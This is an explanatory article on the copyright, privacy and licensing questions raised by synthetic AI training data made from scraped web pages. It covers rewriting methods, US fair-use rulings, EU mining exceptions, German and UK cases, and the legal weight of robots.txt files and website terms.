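# Synthetic Data Made from Scraped Web Content: Copyright, Privacy, Consent and Licensing

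## What is synthetic data made from web content, and where does the law touch it?

Synthetic data is data that a model or algorithm produces, rather than data that people write or record from the world. It may be text, images or rows in a table, and AI developers now use it in very large quantities to train language models. Much of it starts with web scraping, which is the use of automated tools to visit websites and store their content. A model then turns the stored material into something new. The source document is the original scraped page, image or record. The generator is the model that transforms it, and the dataset creator is the person or organisation that runs the generator and assembles the output. A downstream model is one that later trains on the dataset.

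One reason for making synthetic data is the limited supply of new web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) observes that existing collections already cover most of the crawlable web, so developers have turned from gathering more text to improving what they have. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) notes that synthetic data also appeals partly because it seems to avoid the unclear legal status of scraped human writing. How far it does so depends a good deal on how the data is made, and the word "synthetic" covers quite different methods.

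### How a web page becomes synthetic data

Suppose a scraper has stored a local blog post with this sentence in it: "Joan Pettifer opened her bakery in Harwich in 1998, and she will tell anyone who stands still long enough that sourdough rises better in the rain." (The baker, the blog and everything made from them below are invented.)

The most direct method is rewriting. The dataset creator gives the generator the source document and asks for a new version, such as "Joan Pettifer founded a bakery in Harwich in 1998. She maintains that wet weather improves the rise of sourdough." In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure that many later projects follow. They took passages from C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages, and kept each below 300 tokens (words or word fragments) because longer passages tended to lose information when rewritten. They then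 had Mistral-7B, a small open model, paraphrase each passage in one of four styles: the English of Wikipedia, language a toddler could follow, terse and difficult prose, or a conversation of questions and answers. They trained the new model on equal parts rewritten and original text, because rewriting removes the typos and other irregularities that a model has to handle in use.

That last step matters for the law because it means a developer who rewrites pages usually keeps using the originals too. Niklaus and colleagues found that the mixture worked better in all four formats they tried. For instance, models trained only on pages rewritten as tutorials averaged 12.3 across their benchmarks, while models also trained on ordinary web text averaged 14.3.

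Besides rewriting a page, the generator can derive questions and answers from it, such as "When did Joan Pettifer open her bakery? In 1998." This keeps the fact and the name but not the blogger's wording. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA did this at scale. They cut web documents into segments of under a thousand tokens, prompted the generator for yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions with answers, shuffled the pairs and appended them to the segment. Each finished record therefore contains the scraped text word for word, followed by the synthetic questions and answers. Other prompts produce text that has less in common with the page. One format that Niklaus and colleagues tested, a mathematical word problem, might keep nothing of the blog post except a bakery and a date.

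In closed-book generation, the dataset creator gives the generator no source document. If asked for a textbook paragraph on humidity and sourdough, the generator writes one from what it absorbed in training, which may or may not include the blog post. Maini and colleagues describe this as relying on the model as a "knowledge bank". They point out that a generator has to be large to supply the facts itself, though a small one can rephrase a source document.

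A dataset's name is a poor guide to which of these methods produced it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) seeded its "synthetic textbooks" with scraped web documents, though the name suggests a closed-book method. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias and several universities, calls its dataset SYNTH fully synthetic, but the dataset's core questions begin from Wikipedia passages, and the model that answers them sees the passage together with a related one from elsewhere in the collection. There are also hybrids. For one part of the data in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA showed a generator a scientific passage and had it write a hard question that a reader could answer without the passage. The generator then answered the question without seeing the passage. This produced 4.3 million examples.

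For tables and images, the dataset creator instead fits a generator to the scraped collection itself. For example, the creator might start with 40,000 scraped bakery listings, each with an owner, postcode, opening year and number of staff. A model trained on the listings learns which values tend to occur together, such as few staff in small seaside towns. The creator then uses it to generate rows for bakeries that do not exist, such as "R. Hallam, CO12, 2003, 4 staff". Similarly, an image model trained on photographs of shopfronts can generate pictures of shopfronts that were never built. The generator produces each row or picture without access to the source documents, although it was trained on all of them. Sometimes it also memorises a record and reproduces it nearly intact.

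Finally, distillation uses one model's output to train another. A dataset creator might send 50,000 questions about baking to a commercial chatbot, save the replies and train a smaller model on them. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, someone with full access to the larger "teacher" model can train the smaller "student" to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. A customer of a commercial service normally receives only text, so the student trains on the replies as if a person had written them. The customer doesn't need to collect any web pages, but the company behind the teacher did, and its terms commonly restrict what customers may do with the output.

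### The size of the datasets

In 2024 rewriting was still an experiment. Maini and colleagues used about 85 billion tokens of real web text as source material for their main comparisons. By the end of that year Nemotron-CC held 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion synthetic and 4.4 trillion original web text. Its source documents came from 99 snapshots published by Common Crawl, a US non-profit that scrapes the web at regular intervals and lets anyone download the result.

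FinePhrase, which Niklaus and colleagues released in April 2026, is a current example of a dataset made entirely by rewriting. They used a small generator to rewrite documents from FineWeb, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages, as tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and maths problems. This produced 1.35 billion samples totalling 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 hours of graphics processor time. REWIRE, an earlier rewritten dataset of 400 billion tokens, took roughly 352,000 hours, so fairly small organisations can now use the method.

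The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models of the US developer Arcee AI, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion of these came from rewriting web documents, using techniques that extend DatologyAI's earlier *BeyondWeb* (2025).

A synthetic dataset's token count is a poor guide to how many people own its sources. SYNTH has almost 80 billion tokens, about a sixth of FinePhrase, but its makers generated them from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other documents by amplifying each passage a hundredfold. Nearly all of those sources come from one family of websites with published licences. FinePhrase's sources are scattered across the open web, and nobody has listed their owners.

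### Four points at which law can apply

The law can apply when someone collects the pages, builds the generator, uses it to produce the dataset, publishes the dataset, or trains on it. Different parties often carry out these steps. For Nemotron-CC, Common Crawl collected the pages, NVIDIA rewrote them with a ready-made generator, Mistral NeMo, and Common Crawl now hosts the finished dataset for anyone who wants to train on it.

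Collecting a page means storing a copy of it, perhaps against the website's terms or an opt-out. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that scraping will almost invariably pick up personal data, given what the internet contains. The firm was commenting on draft guidelines published in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues joint guidance for the EU's privacy regulators. The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

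Building a generator involves more copies, because training runs over stored text or images. In a rewriting project, another company has normally done this training already, but a dataset creator who fits a generator to scraped listings does the training themselves. When a generator rewrites a source document to produce the dataset, another copy is made, if a brief one, and the output may resemble the source closely or hardly at all.

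Publishing a synthetic dataset passes on whatever remains of the source, and each developer who trains on the dataset copies that material again. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) points out that the EDPB's draft guidelines cover organisations that acquire datasets scraped by others. Reed Smith, another law firm, reads the draft as covering the whole life cycle, from collection to the deployment of a model.

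The table shows where a copy of the source, or personal data, is present under each method. The "personal data" entries apply only if the source documents mention people.

| Method | Collecting the pages | Building the generator | Producing the dataset | Publishing it or training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Full copy; personal data | Copies of the generator's own training pages, usually in another company's hands | Full copy in the prompt; personal data | Names and some wording may remain; full copy if the originals stay in the mix |
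| Questions and answers | Full copy; personal data | As for rewriting | Full copy in the prompt; personal data | Names and facts may remain; full copy if the pairs follow the source text |
| Closed-book generation | None by the dataset creator | As for rewriting | No source shown; memorised text or personal data may emerge | Whatever emerged |
| Fitting a generator to records or images | Full copy; personal data | Full copy; personal data | No source shown; memorised records may emerge | Whatever emerged |
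| Distillation | None by the dataset creator | Copies in the hands of the commercial provider | No source shown, unless the customer's prompt includes one | Whatever the provider's model emitted |

### Some basic legal ideas

Copyright protects expression, the way an author puts something, but not facts or ideas. The US Copyright Act explicitly excludes ideas and discoveries, and the TRIPS agreement, the world trade treaty on intellectual property, draws a similar line for its members, including the EU. Anyone may report that Joan Pettifer opened a bakery in 1998, but the joke about standing still belongs to the blogger. Rewriting prompts roughly follow this distinction, since they mostly ask the generator to keep the information and change the wording. But expression can also lie in the selection and order of details, which a paraphrase may carry over. In the EU, the maker of a database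 can also object to the extraction of a substantial part of it if compiling it took substantial investment. Someone who scrapes bakery listings could therefore infringe that right without copying a sentence.

Copying a work and adapting it are separate rights. In the United States, the copyright owner controls both reproduction and the making of derivative works, such as translations and abridgements. EU law harmonises the reproduction right but leaves adaptation mostly to the member states, except for software and databases. One project can involve both rights. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA stored scraped pages in nine languages, which is reproduction, and had a generator translate them into English. Translation is the standard example of adaptation, even though it keeps almost none of the original words.

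A licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, and only the rights holder, or someone with the rights holder's authority, can grant it. Terms of use are a contract and generally bind only those who have agreed to them. The two often appear together in a dataset's documentation. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, lists several of its web collections under both an open data licence and Common Crawl's terms of use, and places its generated data under the terms of the companies whose models produced it. Su and colleagues also released Nemotron-CC under Common Crawl's terms. Common Crawl did not write the pages it stores, so a downloader who follows those terms has kept an agreement with Common Crawl but may still need permission from the people who wrote the pages.

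Privacy law protects the person the information describes, regardless of who owns the text. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that, under the GDPR, information is anonymous only when it relates to no identified or identifiable person. The blogger could release the bakery post under the most permissive licence available, but could not waive Joan Pettifer's rights over what it says about her. A question-and-answer pair that names her may contain none of the blogger's expression and still be as much about her as the original post.

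## May web pages be copied to make synthetic data?

A dataset creator who rewrites web pages copies each page when the scraper stores it and again when the generator reads it. Cleaning the collection usually creates more copies. All this copying needs a justification, even if the finished dataset contains none of the page owners' words. According to a Verfassungsblog post (2025), copying content into a training dataset without a licence is generally illegal unless a specific exemption applies.

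Permission would also make the copying lawful, but a dataset creator who takes millions of pages from Common Crawl cannot ask everyone who wrote them. The United States has one broad copyright exception, fair use, which judges apply case by case. The EU has a list of specific exceptions, two of which cover text and data mining.

### The four fair-use factors

The US Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh, and the party that copied has to make the case for fair use.

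The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The Supreme Court made this test harder to satisfy in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), and a commercial copier whose use shares the original's purpose now needs some other justification for copying. The second factor is the nature of the work, and a poem gets more protection than a factual report. The third is how much the copier took, compared with what the purpose required. The fourth is the effect on the work's market or value, which can include lost sales and licence fees.

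In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California applied these factors to training language models on books.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and threw the paper away. It was building a permanent in-house library, from which it drew collections of books for training.

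Judge William Alsup treated these as separate uses. He held that the training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative." The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, which helped Anthropic. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned, and Anthropic did not share the files with others. He did not extend fair use to the pirated library, because Anthropic had taken books it could have bought and had kept them whether or not it would ever train on them. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) draws the same distinction in its headline, between training on copyrighted works and building pirate libraries.

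Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, instead of going to trial over the pirated copies. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Final approval apparently followed in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

The settlement paid for the piracy and did not change the ruling on training, so it does not set a price for AI training, though it is sometimes treated as if it did. It also covered only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in good time, and few people register a blog post. An American author has to register before suing, and one who registers only after the copying began generally cannot claim statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work. The Harwich blogger, if American, would have to prove an actual loss or a profit that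 the copier made from the post, and either would probably be tiny. A newspaper that routinely registers its articles is in a much stronger position.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta, the developer of the Llama models. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that Chhabria found the use highly transformative, said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, and ruled for Meta because they had produced no evidence of such harm.

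Chhabria nevertheless thought that authors in other cases would often win with an argument now called market dilution. A model trained on books can produce competing books quickly and at almost no cost. If readers buy those, the original authors lose sales, even if no output copies their books. Alsup had dismissed this concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing authors. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because schoolchildren could not write enough books to flood a market.

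Both judges refused to count as a loss the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. Chhabria explained that counting them would be circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles the owner to charge one.

### The Copyright Office

A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had released a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a long analysis of the same question. The report expressly avoids giving opinions on particular cases, and courts need not follow it, but both sides in the litigation can find support in it.

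The Office accepted that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, but it treated this as a matter of degree. A model that a developer trains on one type of work so that it can produce more for the same audience is at best modestly transformative. The Office thought that knowingly using pirated sources should count against a developer but not decide the case. It took three kinds of market harm seriously, namely lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing opportunities. It therefore agreed with Chhabria about dilution but disagreed with both judges about licensing. The Office counted unlicensed copying as harm where owners offer licences that meet developers' needs, or are likely to, but saw no licensing market to damage where licensing is impractical.

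The Office reasoned that nobody compiles a dataset for its own sake, so a judge should assess the copying in light of the use it ultimately serves. This reasoning is particularly useful to makers of synthetic data.

### Copying pages only to rewrite them

Suppose a company scrapes the bakery post, has a generator rewrite it, and trains a model on the result. The company would want a judge to treat the whole process as a single use, training, and the rewriting as a preparatory step. The Copyright Office's approach supports that description. If the judge accepted it, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* would help the company a good deal.

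But Alsup considered each use separately, and a judge who did the same might describe this one more narrowly, as copying the post to make a paraphrase of it. The right to make derivative works belongs to the blogger. Ordinary training uses a page's text to make small adjustments to billions of numbers, while rewriting produces a new version of the page. If that version tells the same story at about the same length, *Warhol* makes it difficult to call the purpose different. The company's best reply is probably that the paraphrase has no human audience, since nobody will read through the 1.35 billion samples in FinePhrase.

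An older line of cases may give the company a stronger argument. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed Accolade to copy entire Sega programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Copying was the only way to get at information that copyright did not protect, and Accolade then wrote its own games. A creator who produces only question-and-answer pairs can make a similar argument. The generator needed the blogger's sentence to extract "Harwich" and "1998", and the finished pair contains nothing else from it. The argument gets weaker as more of the blogger's expression survives, and it hardly helps a creator who asks for a lively retelling that keeps the jokes.

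The nature of the works will vary across a web scrape, from recipes and product specifications to short stories. The dataset's creator normally copies each page in full, which may be reasonable if the generator needs the whole page. Passing the page on is harder to justify. The Copyright Office considers the amount made available to the public separately from the amount copied, and Nemotron-CC's makers appended synthetic questions to the scraped text and made all of that text available.

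Market harm could favour either side. No reader of the Harwich blog will switch to a dataset, and the blogger has probably never sold a licence to anyone. But for a news publisher that sells AI developers licences to its archive, a rewritten archive is a fairly direct substitute for the licence, perhaps more so than a trained model. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* suggest that this lost licence income does not count, but other judges may disagree. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled against the copier in September 2026, though the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI.

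The purpose a source was made for can also matter. In *Discit ergo est* (2023), Robert Mahari and Shayne Longpre distinguish ordinary web text from datasets made expressly for training models. The blogger wrote for people interested in bread, so a developer who trains on the post is using it for something new. But if someone pays experts to write 10,000 model answers and posts them online for AI developers, a scraper who trains on them is using them for their intended purpose. Copying them is much less transformative, and it harms the market they were made for. A general web scrape is likely to include some datasets like this. Someone who rewrites them into more training examples has a considerably weaker defence than someone who rewrites blog posts, even if the generator and prompt are the same.

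The defence looks reasonable for a creator who takes freely accessible pages, extracts facts from them and does not republish the originals, but poor for one who starts from pirated books or other people's training sets. Both judgements are based on analogy, because no American court has yet ruled on copying material in order to rewrite it.

### American cases awaiting a ruling

*In re OpenAI* is closer to web scraping than the book cases are, because the plaintiffs include newspapers that publish online. It combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In September 2026, the defendants asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Microsoft argued that training on books and news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT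 IP Case* reports that the US government had already supported the developers on 1 September, telling Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability for infringement.

Outside parties have since filed opposing briefs. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that nobody can license content at the scale of the internet, and that individual copyrights are poorly suited to addressing a speculative collective harm such as dilution. He would also consider OpenAI's use of dubious sources when assessing market harm, whereas Alsup judged the pirated library as a separate use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replies that training is not transformative, that robust licensing markets already exist, and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against a developer. It also tries to distinguish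 the reverse-engineering cases, including *Sega*.

Sag proposes to measure transformativeness by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. This test favours a chatbot that rarely repeats its training data, but it may not favour a project that rewrites web pages, because each output comes from one identifiable page and realistic use means making a new version of that page.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for Stein's decision.

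In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude reproduces. Lee heard the parties on 21 October 2026 but did not rule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026).

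Her remarks give little basis for a prediction. At the October hearing she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that at a later hearing she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Those categories would matter to makers of synthetic data because, if a song that mixes phrases from many lyrics is acceptable but a close variation on one lyric is not, rewriting pages one at a time would be harder to defend.

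### The EU's exceptions for text and data mining

EU law allows copying without the rightsholder's permission if the copy falls within a defined exception. Directive 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market contains two relevant exceptions.

Article 3 allows research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, to copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out or remove this permission by contract. A company does not qualify, and neither does an institute if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The boundaries are not entirely clear because, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* points out, EU legislation offers little formal definition of scientific research.

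Article 4 is the relevant exception for most commercial dataset creators. It permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, which for web content normally requires a machine-readable statement.

Both articles also make an exception to the separate EU database right, so a creator may extract the bakery listings as well as copy the blog post. They permit making copies but not publishing them. A company could lawfully scrape a million pages under Article 4 and still infringe by posting the originals online beside the rewritten versions.

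### Does making synthetic data count as mining?

The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to produce information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations.

Fitting a generator to bakery listings easily meets this definition, because the model learns a correlation, namely that small seaside towns tend to have bakeries with few staff. Drawing questions and answers from a page also fits fairly naturally, since the generator analyses the text and produces information from it.

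It is more doubtful whether rewriting counts as mining. A generator that turns the bakery post into a tutorial must analyse the post in some sense, but the creator wants the tutorial rather than the analysis. If that is mining, so is machine translation, and it would be surprising if a rule about data analysis exempted every automatic translation of a novel. One answer is that, outside software, the exception lifts the right to control copies but leaves any national right over adaptations in place. Loading the novel into a prompt could then be lawful mining even though the resulting translation infringes.

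A creator could also argue that the copying serves later training. Article 4 exempts copies made "for the purposes of" mining, and the creator copies the page so that somebody can eventually train a model. The EU's AI Act supports the view that training is mining, since it requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4. But the developer trains the model on the rewritten text, not on the text the creator copied. Whether the exception still covers the creator's copy is an open question. The European cases so far concern the steps before and after the rewriting.

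### A dataset maker in court: LAION v. Kneschke

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to online images with their captions. To compile it, LAION downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its caption, and discarded the poor matches. The published dataset does not include the images themselves. The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures listed in the dataset and sued LAION for downloading it.

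The regional court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It held that LAION could rely on the research exception, because making a dataset is a step towards later knowledge, and LAION gave the dataset away. Commercial developers also used the dataset, but the court said this did not matter. He appealed, and the city's higher regional court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. The appeal judges thought LAION could rely on both the general mining exception and the research exception. The stock-photo website's terms had prohibited automated downloading, but the judges did not accept this as a valid opt-out for a download in 2021. They allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

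The LAION case is unusual because the defendant made a dataset and did not train a model. The court accepted that someone who copies works to prepare training data for others can rely on the exceptions. But LAION's software compared pictures with words, which is clearly analysis, and the published dataset contained no pictures. Filtering web pages by quality before rewriting them is closely similar to what LAION did. Rewriting the pages goes further, as does publishing text that may contain parts of the source.

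### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA. The judges accepted that the mining exception can cover copies a developer makes while assembling and analysing training data. But they held that a model which has memorised lyrics contains a further copy of them, and that the exception does not protect this copy because it serves no analytical purpose.

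Dataset creators who run a ready-made generator over scraped pages make only the preparatory copies, but those who fit a generator to scraped photographs or listings may also end up with a model that is itself an infringing copy. This can be so even if the model never reproduces a photograph in the published dataset.

The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, when the same court again ruled largely in GEMA's favour, this time against the music generator Suno. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de, the judgment prohibits Suno from copying certain songs or using them to train its model without permission. That judgment was not yet final either.

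### Like Company v. Google

The EU Court of Justice can settle these questions for all member states, and its first case on generative AI is close to a decision. Like Company, which runs a Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton, published an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the summary included the dimensions of a special pool, which the article did not mention. Like Company sued under the EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles.

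A Hungarian court then asked the Court of Justice whether training a language model on such articles involves reproduction, and whether Article 4 permits it. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his view on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, but he answered them anyway. He thought the mining exception generally permits people to use protected works for training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

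This is the most authoritative statement so far that training counts as mining, but the judges do not have to follow it, and they had only begun deliberating in November. Szpunar (2026) also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of what he writes on the hypothetical questions is provisional. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) objects to the opinion's economics in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, arguing that it depends on the assumption that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found to be true. If publishers cannot afford to refuse Google, their right to opt out is of little use to them.

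Szpunar analysed the chatbot's answers separately from training and was less permissive about them. That analysis may matter more for rewriting scraped pages than his analysis of training. When Gemini answers a question about the news, it retrieves an article, processes it together with the question and generates a new text. A generator that rewrites a scraped page works in almost the same way. In Szpunar's view, whether such a use falls under the publisher's reproduction right depends on whether the provider reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, and on whether the answer merely reports the facts or reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

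The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot serves readers online, while a dataset creator may work in private, and because Szpunar did not regard training as an online use of the press. But if the judges adopt his reasoning, the favourable answer on training may not cover a creator who rewrites news articles. Copying an open page would look fairly safe for extracting facts but not for producing a close retelling.

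### Britain and Japan

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and has no equivalent of Article 4. Its own exception for computational analysis covers only non-commercial research. A company that scrapes pages in Britain to rewrite them therefore needs a licence or some other defence.

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows how much depends on where the copying takes place. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of training its image generator on millions of Getty's pictures. It dropped this part of the claim during the trial in June 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into Britain. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model did not store the photographs, and Getty later obtained permission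 to appeal on this point. A week after the High Court's ruling, the Munich court found that a model could contain copies, though it had evidence that lyrics had been memorised. For now, a creator who trains a generator on scraped images abroad is at less legal risk using it in Britain than in Germany.

Japan is more permissive than either. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work, to the extent necessary, for purposes such as data analysis that don't involve a person enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article applies to businesses and gives rights holders no general opt-out. It also covers uses beyond copying, so a developer who collects works may in principle pass them to another developer for training.

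The article does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Guidance issued in 2024 by Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, which is close to Mahari and Longpre's distinction. The guidance also excludes copiers who intend the system to output the creative expression of its sources. Someone who turns bakery posts into factual questions for a model runs little risk of being excluded on this ground. If they instead copy a comic writer's columns so that the generator can produce similar jokes, the purpose begins to look like enjoyment, even if the columns are first used only by a training program.

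### If the creator deletes the sources afterwards

Some dataset creators delete the scraped pages after generating the synthetic data. In the United States, this does not undo any infringement, which occurred when the creator copied the pages. Similarly, Alsup held that Anthropic's later purchase of some of the books it had pirated would not remove its liability, though it might reduce the damages.

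Deletion can still improve a fair-use defence. Anthropic had difficulty partly because it kept the pirated books permanently, including books it had decided not to use for training. A creator who keeps no archive has to defend only the copying that the rewriting required. Once the creator expects a lawsuit, however, they can no longer delete the copies, because American law requires parties to preserve evidence.

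In the EU, deletion is closer to an obligation. Article 4 allows a creator to keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and the German version of the rule expressly requires the creator to delete them afterwards. A company that keeps its scraped pages in case a better generator becomes available would have to argue that the mining has not finished. Research organisations have more freedom because Article 3 lets them store the copies securely for further research, including to verify their results.

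Quick deletion also does not bring a creator within the EU's separate exception for temporary copies, which exists mainly for things like browser caches. The regional court rejected this argument when LAION made it. LAION had deliberately downloaded the images to analyse them and had itself programmed their deletion, so the copies were neither transient nor incidental.

Many developers train on the original pages alongside the rewritten text, so they can't delete the scraped pages until training ends. A dataset creator who deletes all the scraped pages loses the easiest way to show which pages the dataset came from and how little of their wording it kept.

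## Do robots.txt files and website terms bind a scraper?

Website owners who object to scraping usually say so in their terms of use, which they write for people, or in robots.txt, a file they write for software. A scraper can technically ignore both, but whether that is legal depends largely on the country and on whether the owner did more than ask scrapers not to collect the content.

### What robots.txt can express

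A robots.txt file is a short text file at the root of a website. It follows a convention from 1994, the Robots Exclusion Protocol, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, formalised in 2022. Well-behaved crawlers, the programs that collect pages by following links, read the file before they request anything else. The Harwich blogger might write:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
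Allow: /recipes/
```

This is a request that CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, stay away from everything except the recipes. Other crawlers may go anywhere, because the file doesn't mention them. An asterisk in place of "CCBot" would apply the request to every crawler the file doesn't name separately.

A blogger can use robots.txt to choose which crawlers to refuse and which pages to keep from them, but not to control what anyone does with a page afterwards. For example, it has no way to express "index this page but do not use it to make synthetic data". Some companies run separate crawlers for search and for training, so the blogger can block one and admit the other. That doesn't work with Common Crawl, which uses a single crawler to build an archive that anyone can download for any purpose.

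A blogger may not control their site's robots.txt file, since a hosting platform often writes one for all its customers. The 2022 robots.txt standard also describes the rules as requests and states that they are not a form of access authorisation.

### Terms of use as a contract

A visitor who registers and ticks a box has agreed to the terms. Agreement is harder to show when the terms sit behind a link at the bottom of the page. American courts generally enforce such terms only against a visitor who knew about them, or could hardly have missed them, and then did something that signalled assent. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a link alone did not bind a customer. But in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York bound a company that queried a database every day,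 because it knew the terms and kept coming back. A scraper that continues after receiving a lawyer's letter quoting the terms is therefore more likely to be bound than one that never saw them.

In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and had collected public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. Courthouse News reports that he read Meta's terms as prohibiting only logged-in scraping, because a visitor without an account is not a "user" and sees no terms before registering. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, he reasoned that a scraper "stands in the same shoes as a visitor" if it doesn't use an account.

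In 2022, Chen had ruled against hiQ Labs, a company that analysed staff turnover, holding that it breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping public profiles and using them in its products (*Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2024). Rahman and Santacana (2023), in *Beyond Fair Use*, note that hiQ had accepted the agreement because it had a LinkedIn business page and bought advertisements there. Most companies that make datasets have similar accounts on the large platforms. Staying logged out may not protect them if the terms they accepted also cover scraping done without the account, and a platform can rewrite its terms to make that clear.

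A dataset creator who downloads the bakery post from Common Crawl has not visited the blog or agreed to its terms. If those terms bound anyone, it was Common Crawl, which collected the post from the blog.

Contracts can restrict scraping somewhat more under European law. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that a website operator can use a contract to restrict the use of a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. The Article 4 mining exception doesn't override contract terms that restrict mining either.

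### When copyright law displaces the contract

Contract claims in the United States arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces state claims that are copyright claims under another name. A claim survives if it requires proof of something extra that makes it different in kind. Judges disagree about whether a broken promise not to copy is enough. An appeals court in Chicago thought it was in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), but in 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected the lyrics website Genius's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions.

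In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup dismissed a suit over the scraping and sale of public posts from X, formerly Twitter. X's users own the copyright in what they write, and X has only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup held that X was trying to use its terms to control who could copy its users' posts, even where fair use would allow the copying, and that this conflicted with the Copyright Act. X's claims about access to its servers failed because X had not adequately alleged any harm to them.

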